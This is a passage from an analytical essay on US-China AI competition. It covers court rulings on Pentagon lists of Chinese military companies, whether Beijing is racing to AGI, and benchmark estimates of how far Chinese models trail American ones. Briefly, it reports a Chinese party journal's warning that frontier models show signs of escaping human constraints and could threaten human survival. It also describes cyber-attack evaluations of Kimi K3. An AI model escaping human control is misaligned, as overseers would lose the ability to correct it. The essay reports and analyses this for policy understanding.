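DJI won on a different question, whether it contributes to China's defence industry. The Pentagon's report has a section on this, but only the heading is visible in the public version. The district judge had upheld the finding without reading the classified section, relying on arguments from the government's lawyers and facts from other parts of the report. The appeals court ruled that judges may not supply a justification that the Pentagon did not give, and it sent the case back so that the lower court could read the classified section.

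WuXi's victory was clearer because the Pentagon had made plain mistakes. Its report stated that AVIC, a state arms maker, owned 5.32% of WuXi through an investment fund, but WuXi shares actually made up 5.32% of the fund. WuXi calculated that the fund's holding was worth about $200,000, or 0.001% of the company, and that a real 5.32% stake would have cost about $850 million.

The report also claimed that WuXi had conducted studies with a PLA hospital and with universities under SASTIND's supervision. The Chinese government table cited in the report listed WuXi's subsidiaries only as outside laboratories, and listed drug companies such as Novo Nordisk as the applicants. The same table listed the University of Michigan as the applicant for a study at a hospital of Peking University, one of the universities the Pentagon had cited as evidence against WuXi. The U.S. District Court for the District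 of Columbia remarked that the Pentagon's logic would make "a member of the Big Ten", the American college sports league to which Michigan belongs, a Chinese military company.

That ruling could also help Alibaba because the judge doubted that the law recognises "indirect" affiliation, though he did not decide the point. Grammatically, "directly or indirectly" seems to apply to ownership and control but not to affiliation, whose definition already includes informal association. If other judges adopt that reading, the SASAC ground against Alibaba would fail as the Pentagon has worded it, and the listing would depend on the MIIT ground.

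Eleven days later the appeals court decided the case of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, held that the Constitution requires the Pentagon to show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the label becomes final. The Pentagon had objected that a warning would give companies time to hide their ties. The court did not see how this concern applied to Hesai, a publicly traded company that the Pentagon had already labeled once.

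DJI had lost on a similar complaint in the same court four days earlier because it chose a weaker argument. It claimed that the label had shut it out of its business, which was hard to believe because DJI is the world's largest drone maker. Hesai argued that it had lost the right to compete for federal contracts, as every company on the list automatically does.

### What a ruling proves

Judges in these cases decide whether the Pentagon gave reasons that match its evidence and satisfy the law, not whether a company works for the PLA. The Pentagon needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept its conclusion, even if the judge would have concluded otherwise. On national security, courts describe their review as "extremely deferential". They have good reason to defer, since judges have no intelligence service and cannot easily assess how China organises its defence industry.

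Because courts defer to the Pentagon, a government victory is weak evidence that a company has military ties. The courts have so far accepted that DJI receives state help through a programme that also covers a great many other companies. That is far from a finding that DJI supplies the PLA, even if other evidence shows that it does. A government defeat is stronger evidence that the Pentagon's work was poor, because a judge who gives the Pentagon the benefit of the doubt and still rules against it must have found a serious fault.

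But winning in court does not prove that a company has no ties to the military. The judge in WuXi's case expressly left open whether the fund's tiny holding could count as ownership and whether laboratory work could amount to affiliation. Those questions were for the Pentagon, which had not addressed them. The Pentagon could write a better report and list WuXi again, much as it did with Hesai in October 2024, when it withdrew the first designation during Hesai's lawsuit and issued a new one the same day with additional evidence.

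Secret evidence makes the rulings even harder to interpret. Since 2024 the law has expressly allowed the government to show classified material to the judge alone. This protects sources, but a company may lose because of a report it has never seen. WuXi could expose the mistake about the 5.32% only because the Pentagon's sources were public web pages. If a classified report on Alibaba contained a similar mistake, Alibaba's lawyers might never find it. Outsiders also could not tell whether the secret evidence was stronger than the published grounds. The appeals court has let the lower court decide how much of the classified file DJI or its lawyers may see.

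### Alibaba's injunction

Alibaba sued in California, where judges can draw on the Washington appeals court's decisions but don't have to follow them. It challenges the designation and, separately, the lobbying rule. It claims the rule violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the right to petition the government.

The rule quickly led Washington's most powerful lobbying firms to cut ties with Alibaba and other listed companies, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026). A source told Reuters that Alibaba itself had fired dozens of its lobbyists. Either way, a company that wanted to get off the list had lost many of the people it would normally use to persuade officials.

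In early July the government agreed not to enforce the rule against Alibaba while the judge, Eumi Lee, considered the matter. On 26 October she granted a preliminary injunction. It bars the government from denying companies Pentagon contracts for doing business with Alibaba's lobbyists (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). Two BYD subsidiaries had brought a similar First Amendment challenge in September.

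The October order restored Alibaba's access to lobbyists but left the company on the list and the ban on Pentagon contracts with it in force. The order did not decide whether Alibaba is affiliated with MIIT or SASAC. If Lee later follows the Hesai decision on Alibaba's complaint about unfair procedure, the company could win the right to see and answer the unclassified evidence but remain on the list while the Pentagon reconsiders.

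## Does control over companies make their progress the state's progress?

A court can decide whether Alibaba belongs on a Pentagon list without deciding whether Alibaba's progress in AI is also China's. American officials make that larger judgment all the time, usually through some version of this argument:

1. Beijing can direct Chinese companies.
2. What the companies build reaches the PLA.
3. Beijing wants AI for strategic advantage and is racing to the frontier.
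4. Each commercial advance is therefore an advance for Chinese national security, and the companies amount to a single competitor.

Officials seldom spell out the whole argument. In April 2025 the House committee on competition with China described DeepSeek, in the title of a report, as "the CCP's Latest Tool" for spying, stealing and getting round export controls. Later that year its chairman, John Moolenaar, argued that Chinese law required Alibaba to hand over what Beijing wanted. The White House has described AI development as a race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said it was "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", a line quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). Donald Trump's version in September 2026 was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum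 and Dung, 2026).

There is good evidence that Beijing can stop a company from doing something, and that the PLA uses commercial models it downloads or buys. It is much less certain whether China is racing, and even if it is, a dozen rival companies do not automatically act as a single competitor.

### What would count as racing?

Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's strict definition, a country races to AGI if its decisions about AI come mainly from the wish to get there before anyone else. Wanting a strong AI industry, or an army that uses AI well, is not enough.

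American policy depends heavily on what Beijing intends. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing then scores higher whatever the rival does, so Washington would hardly need to know China's plans. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing itself makes catastrophes more likely, including a preventive war or the loss of human control over AI, and that these would hurt the winner too. Once those harms are counted, racing might make sense against a rival that is certain to race, but not against one that is undecided and may be reacting to what America does.

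### Beijing's plans

The State Council's 2017 plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Jamestown Foundation's October 2025 essay *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* finds AGI already in that plan, which lists "general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" among its research subjects. But the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI. Qian writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that in 2017 the term could safely be read as general-purpose AI.

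Xi Jinping describes AI in competitive terms. In 2018 he told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that AI was a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, he urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Jamestown interprets this as a tacit endorsement of AGI. But in its headline for the same session, Xinhua stressed self-reliance and an orientation towards applications, and Xi could have said all of this without having AGI in mind.

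Applications also dominate the "AI Plus" programme of August 2025. Its best-known targets are for adoption, with the State Council wanting the use of intelligent devices, AI agents and similar applications to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government whose main aim was to build AGI first would probably not measure itself that way. Jamestown describes the programme's targets as linked to AGI, but the passages it quotes are about scientific models, new kinds of enterprise and public administration, and none mentions AGI. Jamestown is more convincing when it argues that Beijing does not see wide use and frontier research as alternatives, since sales pay for research that leads to better models, which in turn bring in more sales.

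It also has good evidence from local government. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI. In 2023 the city announced measures to pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore "new paths" to AGI. So some Chinese officials have paid for AGI research for years, though on a far smaller scale than a national crash programme.

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is the strongest national text supporting the view that China is racing to build AGI. It encourages researchers to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The next sentence deals separately with general-purpose models, so the term can no longer be read as simply meaning those. Still, "explore" is a mild verb, and AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" is slang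 for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything.

Qian also traces some of the plan's wording to scientists who had been using it for a year or two. Qian's most direct example of scientists' influence is a briefing that Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the Politburo at the April 2025 session. State laboratories present their AGI research as a contribution to AI Plus. If this account is right, the ambition to build AGI is moving up from researchers who need money and official approval. Beijing could still adopt it wholeheartedly, but the plan's mention of AGI is not evidence that the leadership ordered the companies to race.

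Many of these researchers also have a different idea of AGI. The leading American laboratories hope that AI will learn to write the code for its own successors. Chinese scientists more often argue that general intelligence requires robots, or at least systems that act in the physical world and learn from the results. That route would be slower, but it would make better use of China's factories and depend less on chips. Qian suspects the chip shortage helps explain the theory's appeal. Robots appeal to the government because China's workforce is shrinking.

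### Alibaba's superintelligence

The boldest statement of ambition came from a company, Alibaba. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was now a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Wu argues that AI cannot improve itself indefinitely on existing data, which contains only what people have already expressed. He says it would need to act in the world, collect the results and use them to upgrade its own models.

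Wu probably meant it, but he was also selling computing power to an audience of cloud customers, and superintelligence would require enormous amounts of it. Jamestown cites the speech, along with the release of R1, as a sign that "the Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary". This reasoning is circular. If Alibaba's aim counts as the state's because Alibaba answers to the state, the speech is not independent evidence of what the state wants. Meta has declared the same aim, but few people would treat that as evidence of the US government's intentions.

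The speech does show that the head of a large Chinese company can announce this goal without public rebuke from Beijing. Given Alibaba's history, that is some evidence of official tolerance.

### Warnings about losing control

Chinese officials became much more outspoken about the dangers of AI in 2026. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that works to prevent superintelligence from being built. In November Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival.

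According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The language may still reflect only the journal's view.

The essay calls for red lines that no one may cross and room for industry to experiment, but not for a slowdown. It also attacks unnamed countries for imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs. In July, a commentary on Qiushi's website had said more bluntly that refusing to develop and use AI was "by no means" the answer to the risk of losing control. In September, the minister of state security listed six main dangers of AI, including a threat to the political regime, while Beijing dismissed American calls to slow development (Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

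The presidents' meetings that autumn followed the same pattern. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), but they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, even as the two countries compete (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

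Leaders can fear losing control of AI and still race to build it. American and Soviet leaders dreaded nuclear war but built tens of thousands of warheads. Beijing rejected calls to slow down AI development, even though a slowdown would have set back the front-runner most. That is evidence against the suspicion, which an American sceptic might hold, that Beijing talks about safety in order to hold back the United States. The simplest explanation is that Chinese leaders are worried about AI but want its economic benefits too much to pause.

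### What Beijing does

Beijing's actions are better evidence of its aims than its speeches, and its handling of chips is hard to reconcile with a race to AGI. In 2025 the internet regulator told companies to cancel orders for an Nvidia chip, and officials encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips, an attempt that failed. A government that mainly wanted to reach AGI first would have let its best laboratories buy every chip they could find. Beijing did roughly what we would expect if it wanted independence from American suppliers. It could want both and accept a delay now for a secure supply later, but that would make sense only if the race were very long.

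The national AI fund is also small, at little more than a hundredth of what the biggest American technology companies will spend on computing clusters in 2026. Local governments often invest to support manufacturing. Liuzhou, a car-making city, put 200 million yuan (about $28 million) into the robot maker UBTECH so that its machines would work in local supply chains, according to Harvard D3, a business research institute. Rendall and colleagues add that AI development lacks the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They say Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, because it has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls.

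The best reason for caution is Qian's point that Chinese laboratories may already be doing what Americans would call racing, without using the word. In September 2025 a state-backed institute in Shanghai described a system that feeds the records of AI agents' work back into training, and reported that the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax, which its Chinese peers consider purely commercial, said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither presented the work as recursive self-improvement. The subject has since been discussed openly, and jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

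These examples are good evidence that Chinese companies are competing at the frontier, but weaker evidence about the government, because any software company has reason to automate programming, whatever it believes about AGI.

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) made a good case that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target and were pursuing economic development through the wide use of AI. The Five-Year Plan has since weakened that case a little. The public record clearly shows that Beijing wants AI for strategic advantage, but there is little evidence that it is racing to AGI. This could change quickly, and Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could persuade China to start racing. Some of that talk also benefits American companies that want more support and less regulation.

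### Rival companies do not add up to one competitor

Even if Beijing were racing, adding up its companies' achievements would exaggerate what the state has. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence figure cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Most of them duplicate work done elsewhere. If Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu each spend a fortune to build a model six months behind the best American one, China is no closer to the frontier than if only one of them had done so.

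Duplication has some benefits, because three teams are less likely to all make a given mistake than one team is, and Chinese laboratories can study each other's published weights and methods. But rival companies each hold part of China's limited computing capacity, and Moonshot cannot train on Alibaba's spare processors unless Alibaba rents them out. American capacity is also split, but the pieces are much larger. Anyone who compares China's total capacity with that of a single American laboratory is assuming that Beijing has merged its companies' data centres, and there is no public sign of that.

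Commercial success even uses up chips that the state might want. Those used to answer shoppers' questions on Qwen are unavailable for training or for military work, which matters because China has a chip shortage.

Armed forces are also slow to adopt AI. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI, in which Chinese defence experts complained of poor data, weak networks and inadequate testing, and doubted whether commanders could trust the systems. Most of the articles predate today's language models, which help with some of these problems, for example by sorting reports in several languages. But the models don't make up for the lack of records from real combat, or make generals willing to rely on a machine's advice.

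### Power through wide use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain power from technologies with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity and computers, mainly by spreading them rather than by inventing them first. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook its rivals by spreading machine tools and standardised parts across its industries. Japan outdid America in several areas of electronics in the 1980s, but America then made better use of computers in the rest of its economy. In Ding's account, the most important factor is a large supply of ordinary engineers who can apply a technology.

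On this view, a new Kimi model increases national power only if Chinese hospitals, factories and ministries use it productively, which takes years. Ding has found that China ranks much lower at spreading technology than at inventing it, so Americans who look only at Chinese laboratories tend to overrate the country.

His argument can also make China look more dangerous. China's AI Plus programme aims to spread AI, and the country trains enormous numbers of engineers. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* warns that American companies are pursuing AGI while Chinese ones deploy "good enough" models at about a tenth of the price. If the Chinese approach succeeds, Alibaba's work installing Qwen in offices will matter more than its talk of superintelligence. It is not yet clear that it has succeeded, because surveys disagree about which country uses AI more.

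Ding's cases unfolded over decades, and people did the adapting. AI that improves itself, or installs itself in a company's systems, might spread much faster than electricity did and give its inventor a lead that nobody can close. Anyone who expects this within a few years has reason to give Ding's cases less weight.

### A state that can wait

A good reply to all of these objections is that Beijing does not need to direct companies today if it can take what they have built when it needs to. Britain did not run the Cunard shipping line, but it requisitioned Cunard's *Queen Elizabeth 2* to carry troops after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. Competition may even suit such a state, because private investors pay for the failures and the government can later choose the winner.

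China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the authorities to requisition civilian resources in an emergency, with compensation. They could also use the kind of informal pressure that made Ant and Manus comply. American presidents have comparable powers under the Defense Production Act of 1950, but an American company could challenge an order in court and in public.

The strength of this argument depends on which company assets the state would take. The weights of a closed model fit on a few storage drives, and officials could have them within a day. Data centres would take longer to convert to military use, because other customers are using them and military networks need separate security. Engineers are the hardest to requisition. Officials can order them to report for work and forbid them to go abroad, but can't easily make them come up with good ideas. A commercial model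 would also still need military data, testing and trained operators.

Americans should count Chinese commercial AI as a reserve that Beijing could draw on, but give it less weight than AI the state already uses, because converting it would take time and effort. A navy similarly counts foreign merchant ships, but not as destroyers. The difference in weight should shrink if AI could do the conversion work itself. It would almost disappear if a single model could give its owner a decisive advantage, because the state would then only need to seize one laboratory at the right moment.

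### Following one model to a PLA unit

Suppose Moonshot publishes a strong new Kimi model and a PLA unit wants to use it to plan supplies. The unit could instead download an open-weight model from an American or European company, so Kimi's value to the unit depends on what it offers that those models don't.

| Step | With a foreign open-weight model | What the Chinese model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading the weights | Just as easy, whatever the licence forbids | Better performance, if it is the stronger model |
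| Getting approval | Security officers may fear hidden flaws, and the model may be weaker in Chinese | Less suspicion and usually better Chinese |
| Installing it on military servers | May need conversion from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's | Often less conversion work |
| Training it on military records and connecting it to supply databases | The contractor does this alone | Possibly, help from Moonshot's engineers |
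| Replacing it a year later | Depends on whether the foreign company still publishes its weights | The state could demand a newer model, published or not |

The PLA gets the most visible gain, better performance, because the model's weights are public, not because Beijing controls Moonshot. Every other army, including America's, gets the same gain. The model is also easier to approve and install because it is Chinese, and this would be true even if Moonshot's founders hated the Party.

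Control matters only in the last two steps, developers' help and the demand for a newer model. Public evidence that developers have helped the PLA is weak. It consists mostly of the State Department's accusation against DeepSeek and reported visits by PLA personnel to Zhipu. The demand for a newer model is hypothetical so far, but it is the strongest reason to care who governs Moonshot. If other Chinese companies follow Alibaba in keeping their best models closed, the PLA will no longer be able to download them and will need a contract or an order to get access.

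For open-weight models, the American argument reaches a partly correct conclusion for the wrong reason. Moonshot's release of a Kimi model helps the PLA, but it would do so even if Beijing had no power over the company. The argument from control is much stronger for closed models.

The PLA notice that listed four competing Chinese model families also suggests that buyers regard them as substitutes. If so, it matters little to the PLA whether one company falls behind the other three or catches up with them.

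### Private does not mean independent

Private ownership does not prove that a company is independent of the state, though critics of the American argument sometimes treat it as proof. Manus had private owners, and its sale was still blocked. Shareholdings determine who receives the profits and usually who appoints the managers, but they reveal little about which of the state's requests those managers could refuse.

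Nor would real independence make a company irrelevant to the PLA, as Chinese military researchers showed when they built a chatbot on Meta's Llama.

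## How far behind are Chinese models, and why do the estimates disagree?

American judgments of the race depend on both who controls Chinese models and how good they are. In 2026, testers put the best Chinese models six weeks to eight months behind the best American ones. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they tested and how they calculated the lag.

### Months, points and percentages

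The longest record comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines the results of many benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) into a single score for each model. On its index, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap reached 14 months in May 2024, just as a Chinese model passed OpenAI's GPT-4. At its narrowest, the gap was four months.

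For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and calculates how long ago an American model first beat its score. It treats scores within one point as equal. The data end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. But an Alibaba model had come within 1.5 points of o3 in July, and the margins of error on the two scores overlap heavily. If Epoch had treated scores within two points as equal, its estimate of the lag at the end of 2025 would have been roughly two or three months shorter.

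CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of two months. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, so it could not simply pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference |
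|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 33 |
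| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity challenges | 71% | 32% | 39 |

DeepSeek's model is close behind on six of these tests and far behind on three. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test, and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come from a set that few outsiders have seen, so DeepSeek is very unlikely to have trained on either.

CAISI turns such results into one number with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the question is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each of five subject areas equal weight. It then puts ability on a scale where 400 points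 multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's (10^(460/400)). If DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance, and if DeepSeek's has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 should have about a 60% chance. Given CAISI's margins of error, the multiplier could be from about 11 to 18.

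CAISI's method is open to several objections. It assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at cybersecurity gets a middling score that describes neither. It also assumes that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally well, whereas Epoch estimates how well each benchmark does so. CAISI ran only some of the cybersecurity tasks on DeepSeek's model and estimated its results on the rest statistically. Outsiders cannot check PortBench while its tasks are secret, though publishing them would let developers train on them.

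British government testers found a shorter lag, at least in cybersecurity. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind closed models. In 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The seven-month figure comes from simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack unaided. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks security skills or because it cannot sustain a long task.

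The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much the estimates depend on the choice of test. The model was two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, five on the British short tasks, at least seven on a simulated network and eight on CAISI's full set.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, published in April, seems to contradict all of these figures. It called the gap between the best American and Chinese models "effectively closed", at 2.7%. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the scores from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464.

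A 400-point gap on Arena's scale also multiplies the odds by ten, but these are the odds of winning a vote. A 39-point gap multiplies them by 10^(39/400), or 1.25, so voters prefer the leader about 56% of the time. That advantage is small, but "2.7%" describes it poorly, because the figure is 39 divided by 1,464 and the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would increase it to 8.4%, even though voters would prefer the same answers just as often.

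The Next Web also compares the 2.7% gap in Arena scores with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Those earlier gaps were measured on benchmarks, so the comparison cannot show how much the gap has narrowed. Arena voters also choose by style when both models answer an everyday question well, so those votes are weak evidence of which model could solve a much harder problem.

Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The drop from 9% to 6% probably reflects a single strong release, GLM-5.2. In October the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3%, "the lowest on record", in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Converting any of these percentages into months requires knowing how fast the scores were rising.

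### The week America's lead disappeared

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its results on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old. In Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website), K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

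Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opened by saying that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China lagged by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But Moonshot itself acknowledged that K3's overall performance "still trails" that of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in a passage Clark quotes in *Import AI 465*.

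The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 also found that the 35 benchmarks included none on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or very long documents, and almost no serious mathematics. Two-thirds of them tested either vision or work as an agent. They support the claim that K3 was at the frontier in coding, but not in general.

A week after the launch, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published joint results on cyber capabilities, a field that Moonshot had left out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. The first was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The second test used 41 recent flaws in browser software. The best American models reached the highest level of severity on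 an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 never reached it. Overall scores were 32.2% for K3 and 76.2% for the American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

These gaps are too large to be noise, but the testers noted several limits. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the results were preliminary and came from a small set of tests. The simulated network had no defenders, and raising an alarm carried no penalty. K3 can complete the whole attack, but not reliably. It succeeded in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven out of ten.

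The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers get the versions with safeguards, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. For someone without special access to the American models, the practical gap in this field was therefore smaller than the scores suggest, and may not have existed.

Cybersecurity could also be an unusually weak subject for K3. The Decoder suggests that a model distilled from Claude would have picked up little of it, since Anthropic blocks Claude's answers on the subject. Broader measures put K3 closer to the American models but disagree on the gap. By scaling01's calculation, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of Artificial Analysis, which gives a lot of weight to agents and short coding jobs. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's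 index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

The headline was right about building web pages but overstated progress in advanced AI, since a model that is five months behind overall has not caught up. Fedasiuk still had a better case than these results alone suggest, because even a five-month gap is smaller than the six to eight months he was arguing against.

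### October to December 2026

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closer still for a few weeks. It was released on 23 October and scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, three points below Claude Opus 5.5 and two above Anthropic's Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). By this measure, Anthropic was the only American company with a better model on the market. Newer American models then overtook K3.1 Pro, as they had overtaken K3 that summer. In early December, it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

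*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), from 3 December, gives the newest estimate of the gap in units of time. It measures how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. K3.1 Pro took 93 days, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, took 177.

Ergo shows that the lag for open-weight models can differ from the lag for China. Analysts have often treated the two as the same because nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight. Epoch AI put the best open-weight models four months behind on average from January 2026, in data that run to May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reached the same figure for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Using open-weight models to measure China's lag is less reliable now that Alibaba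 keeps Qwen4-Max closed. If the best Chinese models are closed, estimates based on open weights will make China look further behind than it is.

### Where the counting starts

Testers can agree on every score and still disagree about how many months behind Chinese models are. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index. That puts it between OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025 with 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025 with 153.5. The best American score hardly moved between those two releases, so a small difference in score can change the estimated gap by months.

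K2.6 was more than eight months behind if the count starts when an American model first reached roughly its level, but five months behind if it starts when an American model first clearly exceeded that level. Epoch counts in the second way. CAISI fits trend lines to the scores of both countries' best models, but it also notes, as an illustration, that DeepSeek V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Some of the difference between Epoch's recent figure and CAISI's may come from the choice of starting point rather than from disagreement about how good the models are.

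A lag measured on the day of release is also shorter than one averaged over time. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that is three months behind, then releases its next model six months later. If American models improve steadily and no other Chinese company does better in the meantime, the lag grows from three months to nine before the new model arrives, averaging six months. Raschka's 93 days is a lag at release, while Epoch's seven months is an average over every day since 2023, so the two figures are closer than they look.

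scaling01 separates both of these from a forward-looking lag, which is the time until a Chinese model matches the best American model of today. This is a forecast, and it can be much longer. For Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, scaling01 expected Moonshot and Zhipu to draw level in late December. That would be more than eight months later, although K3 itself was only about five months behind by the backward-looking count. K3.1 Pro may have beaten the forecast. By Raschka's measure it matched an American frontier model from late July or later, though on a different index.

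Unreleased models such as Mythos Preview also complicate the count. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February, more than three months before the company launched the similarly capable Fable 5 for general use in June. K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, but 142 days after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. The public date is the right one for a customer choosing a product, but the internal date, which outsiders rarely know, matters more to a government worried about which country will first have a dangerous or decisive capability.

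Counting from internal dates would not necessarily lengthen the lag, because Chinese companies may hold back models too. scaling01 thinks it would, partly because American companies test for safety more thoroughly and so release later, which could add about a month. This is a reasonable guess. In the week of K3's launch, scaling01 also suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models because the legal rules for releasing them were unclear.

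### Tuned models, prices and interested testers

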